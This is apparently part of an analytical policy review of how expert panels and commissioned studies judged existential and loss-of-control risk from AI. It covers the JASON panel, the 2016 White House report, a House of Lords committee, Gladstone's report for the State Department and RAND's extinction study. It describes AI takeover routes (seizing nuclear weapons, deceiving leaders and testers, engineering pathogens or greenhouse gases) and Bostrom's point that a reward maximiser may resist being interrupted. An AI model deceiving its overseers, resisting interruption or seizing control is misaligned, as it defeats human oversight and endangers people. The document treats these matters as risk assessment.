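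The JASON panel wrote in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that, to most computer scientists, the existential threats people attribute to AI "seem at best uninformed". The panel's grounds were majority opinion in the field, the small size of AGI research, and the subject's popularity with futurists and science fiction writers.

Seventeen people briefed the panel over three days in June and July 2016. Nine came from universities, one from Google, and seven from the Pentagon, military laboratories and other federal agencies. Several spoke about general intelligence, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a leading AI researcher who was already warning publicly that people might lose control of AI. JASON described Russell's work on detecting nuclear tests approvingly. But when it discussed existential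 threats for its Pentagon readers, it left out his reasoning and quoted Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a businessman, from a newspaper article.

JASON's appeal to majority opinion may have been accurate. The main American association of AI researchers told the White House in the same year that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence. But JASON cited no survey, and a majority's view carries less weight if few of its members have studied the question. The panel itself observed that AI researchers work in separate compartments, so an expert in computer vision may know little about language. The same reasoning suggests that such an expert may know little about AGI.

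The small size of AGI research was only weak evidence that AGI wasn't close, because this reasoning holds only if AGI comes from the people who use the term. The systems that later made officials take AGI seriously came from mainstream deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. JASON nearly foresaw this. It discussed a picture of a street musician in which software could identify the people and the accordion but not whether a passer-by was about to leave a tip. The panel thought that a large enough dataset on human behaviour might let deep learning handle even that question, and it saw no clear boundary between such abilities and AGI. Current models can easily discuss a picture like this.

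JASON, citing Wikipedia, associated the danger from AI with science fiction, but that association has no bearing on whether the danger is real. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before they were built.

JASON had better support in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a report by a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that no machine had long-term goals of its own or was likely to develop them in the near future. All seventeen authors had backgrounds in AI research. But the report covered only life in North American cities and left out military applications, which makes it an odd source for a defence panel to rely on.

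The panel that JASON quoted against warnings about AI limited its finding to "imminent" threats. According to a press article reposted by the website gotcha!, Russell, a leading source of such warnings, agreed with that finding but questioned whether the report was too rosy overall. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, thought the panel had been hasty in dismissing the risks of unforeseen technological shifts. The finding supported the statement that AI posed no existential threat soon, but it did not justify calling people who worried about later decades uninformed.

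### The evidence JASON took seriously

JASON was far more careful about whether deep learning works reliably. In one of its examples, a network identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which changes to the image would push the network most directly towards "gibbon", and added them too faintly for a person to notice. The network then identified the same panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

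The JASON panel explained why engineers could not simply repair a network's image-labelling errors. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of three million dimensions, and the network has to divide that space into regions for pandas, gibbons and everything else. The boundaries are so intricate that some pockets will always have the wrong label. Nobody can work out the network's response to every possible input by inspecting its millions of parameters. JASON concluded that deep learning was weak on reliability, accountability and verification, and that this could be an obstacle to its use in weapons.

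The panel answered the Pentagon's question about the open letter by saying that methods for verifying AI systems were not yet mature, which is close to what many signatories of the letter were worried about. If nobody can predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, the problem becomes more serious as the system becomes more capable, although JASON could correctly reply that a network that confuses two animals has no aims and isn't going to take over anything. The panel treated unreliability as an engineering problem and existential risk as a popular misconception, and did not discuss whether one might lead to the other.

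The Federation of American Scientists, which monitors government science and secrecy, made JASON's verdict stronger when it summarised the study. It told readers that sentient machines were a long way off and might always remain fiction. JASON had not based its case on sentience, and had said only that there were no present signs of a revolution in AGI.

JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its spending on AGI research "modest" and focus instead on AI that assists people. For a 2017 research budget, that was a sensible judgement of where progress was happening. But the panel was wrong to extend its judgement about the pace of research to the people giving warnings.

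AI100's second panel, in 2021, had a more urgent tone. Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks artificial intelligence* describes AI as having reached a turning point and gives algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception as examples of its risks. The panel also reviewed ways to make AI more general, and an AI100 page from its report covers systems that keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Interest in generality was growing, but extinction was not a leading concern at that stage.

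### The White House case for waiting

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* three months before JASON's report. Its staff had held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Many speakers at the first workshop wanted the government to concentrate on short-term problems, and the Future of Life Institute recorded the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's view that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later.

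The written responses were more varied. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from several of them. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose the extracts for their relevance to safety. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI on the grounds that they assumed a machine could acquire a will and consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's submission described a danger that requires neither, in which an algorithm built to maximise its future reward may have an incentive to prevent people from interrupting it, because an interruption could reduce that reward. The two submissions disagreed about what the warning was, and officials could not settle that by counting the respondents on each side.

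The White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. JASON did not give this reason.

An official choosing a policy would normally weigh its possible outcomes by how likely the fears are to be justified. If the same policy is best whether or not they are, the official doesn't need to estimate that probability. The White House thought this was the case in 2016, because it considered work on current safety and security problems, plus some research on longer-term ones, worth doing either way.

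This is the best argument for inaction in any of the panel reports, because it doesn't require anyone to be wrong about the danger. But it works only while no serious option would be wise if the danger is real and foolish if it isn't. A halt to the most advanced training would be a serious mistake if the fears are groundless, but might be essential if they are sound. Once officials are considering such measures, they have to estimate how likely the danger is.

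The argument also depended on AGI being far off. The White House adopted what it called a private-sector consensus that AGI would not arrive for at least decades, but it also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. People who give even odds on something within 24 years will usually allow some chance of it within ten or fifteen, and the consensus statement left out that possibility.

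The White House asked researchers how the government would know that AGI was approaching. Some suggested watching for success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others suggested a single method that could do work previously requiring several, or progress on transfer learning, the ability to apply what a system learned in one area to another. Large language models, which are trained on text and then used for translation, programming and much else, have arguably passed the last two milestones. But a milestone is useful as a warning only if officials have decided beforehand how to respond when AI reaches it.

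People on both sides could find support in the report. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the report's statement that long-term concerns should have little impact on policy. MIRI called the report "very promising" because it also recommended research on the longer-term problem.

### From a modest portfolio to a race

Congress set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. AGI was within its remit because its legal definition of AI included systems designed to think or act like a human. Its main concern was that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade, and the dangers it emphasised came from hostile governments, surveillance and disinformation. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously in March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on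 AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report contains much more about rivalry than about how the commissioners judged warnings of loss of control.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had made its top recommendation a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission described AGI as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain. Less than eight years earlier, JASON had advised a modest AGI portfolio.

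The commission accepted that AGI was possible but concluded that the United States should get it before China, so this was not a victory for the people giving warnings. Its conclusion fits the pattern Sears described, in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of a danger to everyone. The commission also had a different job from JASON, which had assessed the science rather than a competitor.

Some analysts now avoid judging whether AGI will come. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a study that assumes AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow for the United States and China (CNAS, 2026). This approach lets officials discuss an unprecedented situation without first agreeing on how likely it is, though they still need a probability to decide how much to spend on it.

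### What the Lords committee heard

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry of 2023–24 is the most useful of these cases because its members made a forecast with dates. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised the thirteen members. One of them, Baroness Featherstone, later told the House that the subject was complex for "those of us who are not in the AI or tech industries".

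The members examined the next three years. They found that the literature described risk inconsistently, so they used the impact scale of the National Risk Register. They expected the most immediate dangers, such as AI-assisted fraud and terrorist propaganda, to have minor to moderate effects, and described a reasonable worst case for each. Existential risk did not fit on the scale, so they put it in a separate category.

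The committee took its definition of "catastrophic" from the borrowed scale but did not apply it consistently. In the body of the report, a catastrophic risk might involve more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" over £10 billion in damage. In the conclusion, the committee judged that thousands of UK deaths *and* tens of billions in damage were not likely within three years. A cyberattack that caused £20 billion in damage and killed nobody would be catastrophic under the first wording, but the forecast does not clearly cover it.

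The committee described three routes to catastrophe: a biological or chemical release, destructive cyber tools, and the failure of critical infrastructure that depends on AI. It then asked how anyone could recognise one in advance. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic but had not set out equivalent signs for the worst AI risks. OpenAI told the committee that the science of measuring risks from the most advanced systems was still at an early stage. John McDermid, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the University of York, contrasted AI with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly.

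The members called the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the UK's AI Safety Institute to publish some as an immediate priority. This was probably their most valuable finding. The White House was collecting candidate milestones in 2016, and more than seven years later the British government's most senior scientist could not point to an agreed set.

On existential risk, the committee presented Russell's evidence alongside that of Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, a company that sells language models. Blunsom did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Russell thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". In his view, they lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty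 that solving this would take more than 20 years.

The two positions overlap, since Blunsom was talking about language models and Russell largely agreed that those models alone would not be enough. The main question was how fast researchers would supply what was missing, which Blunsom did not address in his remark. The committee also cited surveys of industry respondents, including some with estimates of a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, and evidence from the Oxford Internet Institute that existing capabilities were very different from those an existential threat would require.

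The committee considered an unprecedented scenario in which governments and companies gradually hand important systems to an AI they no longer understand. It compared the possible toll with estimates of deaths from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The committee concluded that such risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. In its summary, it called wider concerns about existential risk exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

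### What "highly likely" would mean

All these phrases appear in the official UK table of probability words. Applied to the committee's forecast, that table gives the following results:

| The committee's phrase | Period | Official range | Implied chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to happen | Three years | About 95% to under 100% | Above 0 to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not to happen | Ten years | About 80–90% | About 10–20% |
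| "Remote chance" of happening | None given | Above 0 to about 5% | Above 0 to about 5% |

The estimate in the second row, a 10–20% chance within a decade, is higher than many people who campaign on AI risk would give. A committee that accepted that estimate could hardly have called the concern exaggerated.

The first two rows are compatible. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 3% chance over three, which is within the range for "almost certain" not to happen. The third row conflicts with the 10% figure. If the chance that something ever happens is at most 5%, the chance that it happens in the next ten years can't be 10%.

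The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee therefore cannot have meant all its phrases in the official sense, unless it intended "remote chance" to cover only a shorter, unstated period. It took its impact scale from the government and cited the source, but its chapter on risk cites no table for its probability words. The members most likely meant "highly likely" in the ordinary sense of very probable. They seem to have chosen it as a weaker phrase than "almost certain", which they used for the nearer date in the same sentence. They were less sure about ten years than about three, but the wording does not show how much less.

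This matters because British officials learn the table. An analyst scoring the risk for the National Risk Register who took the sentence literally would convert 10–20% over ten years into about 5–11% over five, the Register's usual period for non-malicious risks. That is a likelihood score of 4 out of 5, the same as for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with an impact beyond the top of the scale. An analyst who relied on "remote chance" could choose any figure up to 5%. If that figure covered the whole decade, the score would be 1, 2 or 3.

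Even a much lower figure would not settle whether the concern is a distraction. If the chance of everyone in the UK dying within ten years were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be about 69,000 lives, many times the threshold for a catastrophe. Critics of such calculations object that nobody can tell one in 1,000 from one in a million for an event like this, so the result depends on a guess. That objection is fair, but the committee's claim that the concerns were exaggerated also depends on an estimate of the probability, and the committee published two conflicting ones.

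The committee also rated its forecast "almost certain" without saying how confident it was in that estimate. It had found that there were no agreed indicators for a sudden escalation in dangerous capabilities, which in intelligence analysis is a reason to report low analytic confidence alongside the probability.

### How the Lords verdict has aged

The three-year period ends in February 2027, and the committee's forecast for it looks likely to prove correct. That is only slight evidence of good judgement, because a forecaster who put the chance at 5% would have expected nothing to happen, just like one who put it at one in 10,000.

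The assumptions behind the forecast are a better test. Russell had told the committee that language models lacked long-term planning. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recorded rapid growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone, which suggests that this gap is closing. Completing longer tasks is not the same as being able to overcome human resistance, but the trend makes a ten-year forecast from early 2024 look less secure.

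The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, defended its work when the Lords debated it in November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records her telling the House that the overall assessment "looks sound" and that AI would not cause the societal collapse some gloomy commentators predicted. She also noted that systems were becoming more able to work autonomously, and asked again for better early warning of catastrophic risks, nine months after the committee had called for indicators as an immediate priority.

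Lord Knight, who joined the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee after it finished its report, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but told the House that AI could pose an extinction risk. He cited world leaders, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies who had recognised this. Such endorsements signal that a warning is serious by showing who holds the view. The committee had seen some of the same endorsements and had warned that some organisations might have an interest in playing risks up or down.

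### Panels that set out disagreement

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write it decide its contents. They review published research and do not recommend policies. The 2025 edition records that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because of its severity.

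The 2026 edition's three conditions for loss of control also divide the dispute into parts that people can check separately. A sceptic who thinks models lack the capabilities can say which result would change that view, and a department can see which condition has changed since the last edition. The Lords committee could have used this method to compare the views of Russell and Blunsom, who, if they disagreed at all, disagreed mainly about how quickly capabilities would arrive.

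An official cannot enter a range from "implausible" to "likely" in a risk register, and such a range may give equal prominence to opinions with unequal support. Some critics would add that Bengio, who has warned about extinction, is not a neutral chair. The breadth of the panel partly answers this objection. A better answer is that the report cites its evidence, so critics can check whether his views have shaped the result.

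The United Nations has created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Each year they must produce a policy-relevant summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects that does not prescribe policy.

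The membership rules address a weakness of the earlier panels, whose experts came mostly from one country and often from one profession, but they don't specify how the panel should word a judgement on which its 40 members disagree. Its remit also excludes military uses of AI, so a defence ministry would have to look elsewhere for an international assessment of AI in weapons or nuclear command. Because the United States opposed the appointments, American security officials can easily disregard the panel's findings, however good the science is.

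### Agreed wording and private belief

All these documents record what a group was willing to publish. JASON named its briefers but said they were not responsible for its findings, and it did not report how its own members differed. A unanimous vote, such as the one on the national security commission's report, shows that every commissioner could accept the text, but some may have believed it more strongly than others or weighed its parts differently.

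A panel's agreed verdict can hide very different beliefs. A committee of twelve in which ten members put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade at 1% and two put it at 30% might well settle on "highly likely not". So might a committee whose twelve members all put it at 15%. The average estimate is about 6% in the first committee and 15% in the second, but only the first has members who think the danger is urgent.

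Members also know who will read their work, which gives a parliamentary committee that wants more investment in AI a reason not to sound alarmed. A panel seeking funding for safety research has a reason not to sound relaxed. Panels that advise security bodies may also hold back classified material, although JASON's briefings for this study were all unclassified. To learn what panel members believe, researchers have to question them one at a time, preferably in private.

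## Commissioned studies of extinction and catastrophe from AI

Officials who want more than a panel's consensus statement can pay a few analysts to study a question for a year. In 2022, for example, the US State Department hired a small company, Gladstone AI, to assess the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers at RAND later tried to work out, step by step, how an AI could kill everyone. Other analysts have looked for policies that would make sense whether or not catastrophe is likely.

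### How the State Department came to ask

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. Many of their early listeners agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). The brothers eventually found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. In October 2022, after more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

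Unlike most warnings about AI, the study therefore had a reader with a decision to make. But it was hardly an independent check on Gladstone's views, because the company had already warned the office that hired it about the danger.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the US, the UK and Canada, staff of the leading AI companies, cloud providers and security experts. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* (2024) that his company tried to reach every important group with an informed opinion, including sceptics. It also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in its analysis and recommendations.

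Interviews like these are a good way to collect arguments and inside information, but a poor way to measure opinion unless someone counts the answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Gladstone's fears, made this complaint in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He noted that the most worrying accounts of poor precautions inside the companies came from three people, and asked what percentage of those interviewed thought their own company was unprepared. The accounts are much less alarming if three in 200 thought so than if 150 did.

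Gladstone privately asked experts at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (2024) that Gladstone itself described these estimates as informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz pointed out that an AI campaign that changed the result of a presidential election could count as having global and irreversible effects, so the figures should not be read as estimates of extinction risk.

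The headline-making phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" described Gladstone's worst case. Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as covering events "up to and including" human extinction, and say the degree of risk is highly uncertain. They divide the danger into weaponization, which is a form of misuse, and loss of control. They also call the risks "WMD-like", which places AI in the category the sponsoring bureau already handled.

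### Limits on computing power

Gladstone's plan has five parts. The government would start with temporary safeguards, tighter controls on AI chips and an observatory to keep officials up to date on the field. It would also train officials, write contingency plans and develop "indications and warnings", the intelligence term for signs that a crisis is approaching. The other three parts are more money for safety research, a new agency with the power to license advanced systems, and an international regime with its own inspectors.

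The plan's central measure of safety is the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. Harris and colleagues give the example of a regime that would keep this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to an estimate Mowshowitz cites. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which around 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could sustain at 40% of their rated speed. The regulator would have to know about every cluster of that size. If better algorithms then halved the computing needed, 550 chips would be enough, and the regulator would have to look for smaller clusters too. Gladstone acknowledged that more efficient algorithms could eventually make controls on computing power impractical, and suggested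 that a regulator might explore blocking the publication of research on them.

Gladstone also gave examples of legal thresholds. Specific numbers make a recommendation easier for officials to act on but also easier to attack, and these drew much of the criticism. In one set, the government would ban any training run above 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 had already used. Mowshowitz, who supports limits in principle, thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic level for a ban. Edouard Harris replied that every number only illustrated how to calculate a threshold, and that the document said so in several places. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat the numbers as proposals anyway.

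### A sponsor that kept its distance

The first page of Gladstone's study states that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN and confirmed that the department had commissioned the study. The White House responded to questions by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI and did not take up the proposals.

Responding to a summary from Time, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. He also doubted that a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would work, because developers could move to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more favourable in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat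 report* (2024). He found "a lot of hype" alongside real threats and, according to the headline, thought the plan was a good one.

Mowshowitz's criticism of the argument is harder to answer. Harris and colleagues answered the objection that prominent researchers see little existential risk by pointing out that other prominent researchers see a lot. As Mowshowitz says, this leaves the reader with authorities who disagree and no reason to prefer either side. He thought a government-backed document might help a newcomer take the subject seriously but would not convince an informed sceptic.

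Mark Beall, the third author and a former Pentagon official, left Gladstone to start a super PAC (a political fundraising committee), which launched on the day the study came out. It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Leaving his job to campaign suggests that Beall was sincere, but it also gave sceptics a reason to read the study as campaign material.

Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that his company had met strong resistance behind the scenes when it tried to print words such as "extinction" and even "AGI". If that is right, vocabulary alone counted against a warning in 2023. He thought attitudes had since changed a great deal, and that whole offices now took AGI seriously where there had once been a single believer among many sceptics. His company sells briefings to those offices, so his view of the change may be optimistic.

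### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a study to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they published the results as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer explains that the team counted only the death of every human as extinction, and that they examined whether an AI could cause it without considering whether it would try.

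The team also decided against estimating a probability, and the wide disagreement among published estimates shows why. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures for an AI catastrophe that run from about 10% to the 99.99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10–20% but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The people quoted also disagree on whether "doom" means extinction.

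**Nuclear weapons.** The RAND team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could include AI in its nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or an AI could seize control of the weapons through computer networks. The team found that none of these would cause extinction. If an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the death toll would be enormous, but the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

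**Pathogens.** A disease that infected the whole world and killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99994%. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could be almost 100% lethal, but that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to find and kill these people, using robots or human helpers, while the power stations and data centres it relied on were losing their staff. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, and could not rule it out.

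**Geoengineering.** The last scenario did the most damage to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to organise the production and hide it from international monitors. The study called this "a true extinction threat", though its authors found it unclear how AI would help bring it about, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). (Despite that headline, the study was a desk analysis.)

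The comparison with plastic makes this sound easier than it would be. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, is one of the strongest greenhouse gases known, and the world emits roughly 9,000 tonnes of it a year. At that rate, releasing 300 megatons would take more than 30,000 years. By the UN climate panel's standard figures, that much gas would warm the planet by around 5°C, which would be a disaster but would hardly make the poles too hot to live in. Unless the climate is much more sensitive than scientists expect, this route would take several times more gas than Vermeer suggests.

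The team noted that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The team concluded that extinction was possible, but that it would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen unless someone was trying to cause it.

### Four capabilities to watch for

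Vermeer and his co-authors found that in every scenario an AI would need the same four capabilities to succeed. A government can watch for signs of these capabilities, such as those in the last column of the table.

| What the AI would need | Why it would need it | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Someone has to pursue the last survivors | Models that pursue lethal aims in tests |
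| Links to key physical systems | It needs launch systems, laboratories or chemical plants | AI with direct control of such facilities |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | It needs helpers, and time before anyone notices | Deception that testers fail to detect for long periods |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | Power and computing fail as people die | Power stations and data centres that robots can keep running |

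This partly answers the House of Lords committee's complaint that nobody had agreed warning signs. Two of the four capabilities are fairly easy to observe. An inspector can find out whether an AI controls a chemical plant, and robots that can run a power station without people would be hard to hide. An objective is much harder to detect, because a model's behaviour in tests is weak evidence of its propensities. Deception is also hard to measure, since the most successful cases go unnoticed. Vermeer writes that developers have already seen some capacity for scheming and deception in AI, and that somebody could build a system with all four capabilities without meaning to.

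A government that waited for all four indicators would wait too long, because an AI that could deceive its operators and control important machinery might cause a terrible disaster long before it could do without human maintainers.

### What a failed search can show

The RAND hypothesis is that no scenario of a certain kind exists, so one good example would refute it. Three failed attempts to find an example would not prove it, and how reassuring they are depends on how likely the team was to find a workable route if one existed.

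Suppose an official starts out believing there is a 10% chance that a workable route exists. If the RAND team had a 50% chance of finding such a route, their failure should lower the official's estimate to about 5%. But if the route depended on technology that nobody has invented, the team might have had only a 5% chance of finding it, and their failure should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

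The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, made the second assumption in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of, and that the RAND team was trying to predict the choices of something far cleverer than they were. This is a reasonable point about superintelligence, but no study could produce a result that would refute it. An analyst at a defence ministry can't plan against an unspecified method, and would also be right to ask why unknown methods should escape the limits that RAND found, such as the difficulty of reaching isolated people.

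The RAND team assumed that an AI would have to want extinction, but many of the people who give warnings fear that extinction could be a side effect of some other aim, as when builders destroy an ants' nest because they want the land. *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024) examines a version of this argument, in which almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough system pursued it to the extreme. It identifies the properties a model must have before it can be used to evaluate that claim. The RAND scenarios can't test the claim because they give the AI the goal of causing extinction from the start.

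Vermeer could reply that the last survivors would be just as hard to kill by accident as on purpose, and probably harder. He may be right for the next few decades. The reply is weaker if an AI system controls most of the world's land and energy, because people could then die out for lack of land to grow food.

### Whether only extinction should count

The 2023 statement that many AI researchers signed refers to extinction, and Vermeer's strict definition let the RAND team test that claim as written. The definition also keeps the argument from shifting between a bad accident and human extinction, a common fault in this debate.

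The drawback of testing only for extinction is that a nuclear war that killed billions of people counts as a failure of the AI's plan. The Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the team treated two of the three nuclear routes as serious risks, and set them aside only because some people would survive the nuclear winter. A defence ministry that read only the finding of "no plausible way" to extinction would badly misunderstand the result. Within minutes, such a war would pass the threshold for the highest impact score on the UK's risk register.

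The group's main argument was that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.013% of the Dutch population. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. An AI that had taken control by forcing a surrender could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed, so the group thinks RAND should have studied loss of control.

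The analogy is weak in places. The Dutch army had been fighting a much stronger invader for days, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. In other countries people kept fighting after far heavier losses. But the general point is sound, because permanent subjection would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition even if nobody died. A commenter on the essay objected that the group was moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction. That objection defends the study, but not every policy conclusion Vermeer draws from it.

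The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account of existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse. The RAND scenarios, by contrast, cover only deliberate attacks. The article also reports that RAND's experts disagreed in a panel discussion about whether AI is a direct existential threat, so officials shouldn't treat the extinction study as RAND's settled view.

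Vermeer uses the study to argue against shutting down AI development. He writes that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI, and that nobody should give those up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But weighing the benefits against a catastrophe requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which his team had declined to estimate. A temporary halt would also delay the benefits rather than forfeit them. His recommendations are stronger because they would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. He calls for fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

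### Planning without a probability

Some analysts have made this last kind of reasoning their starting point. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), treat the arrival of AGI as plausible but uncertain and ask what it would mean for national security. They contrast it with the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, which showed physicists a fairly clear path to a bomb. Their five problems are:

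- a country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon" that gives it a decisive advantage
- AGI might shift the balance of economic and military power more gradually
- people without expertise might become able to make weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems might act as agents in their own right and threaten global security
- the pursuit of AGI might itself make the world less stable

Loss of control comes under the fourth problem. An official can put it on the agenda without accepting that it is the most important danger, or even a likely one. The other four problems resemble ones that defence ministries already work on. The list also helps officials find conflicts between policies. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first could frighten a rival into attacking.

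In 2016, the White House thought that the same policy was best whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. An analyst who looks for a robust policy, by contrast, accepts that the best policy depends on the facts, and picks one that would do tolerably well whatever they turn out to be. The invented figures below illustrate this, with higher numbers for greater losses.

| Policy | Loss if the danger is not real | Loss if it is real |
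|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare: early warning, secure data centres, contingency plans | 5 | 40 |
| Halt the most advanced training | 60 | 10 |

Preparing is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of the danger between about 8% and 65%. Officials who disagree strongly about the risk could therefore still agree to prepare. They would still need some agreement about the probability, since someone who puts it at 1% would rather do nothing and someone who puts it at 80% would want the halt. The method also depends on estimates of the losses, which are nearly as uncertain as the probability when the danger is loss of control.

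*Converging Risks* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, takes a related approach, presenting AI as something that combines with existing dangers to global security. Its cover shows IBM data-processing equipment in 1967 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town the US government built to make material for the first atomic bombs. The federation works mainly on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so officials in those fields already know it. The institute has campaigned on existential risk for years, and a sceptical official would probably pay more attention to a document with the federation's name on it than to one from the institute alone.

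If AI matters because it makes nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, the natural response is to strengthen the defences against both. But then no one would be responsible for dealing with a system that escaped human control and caused harm without either.

### Which studies reached a decision

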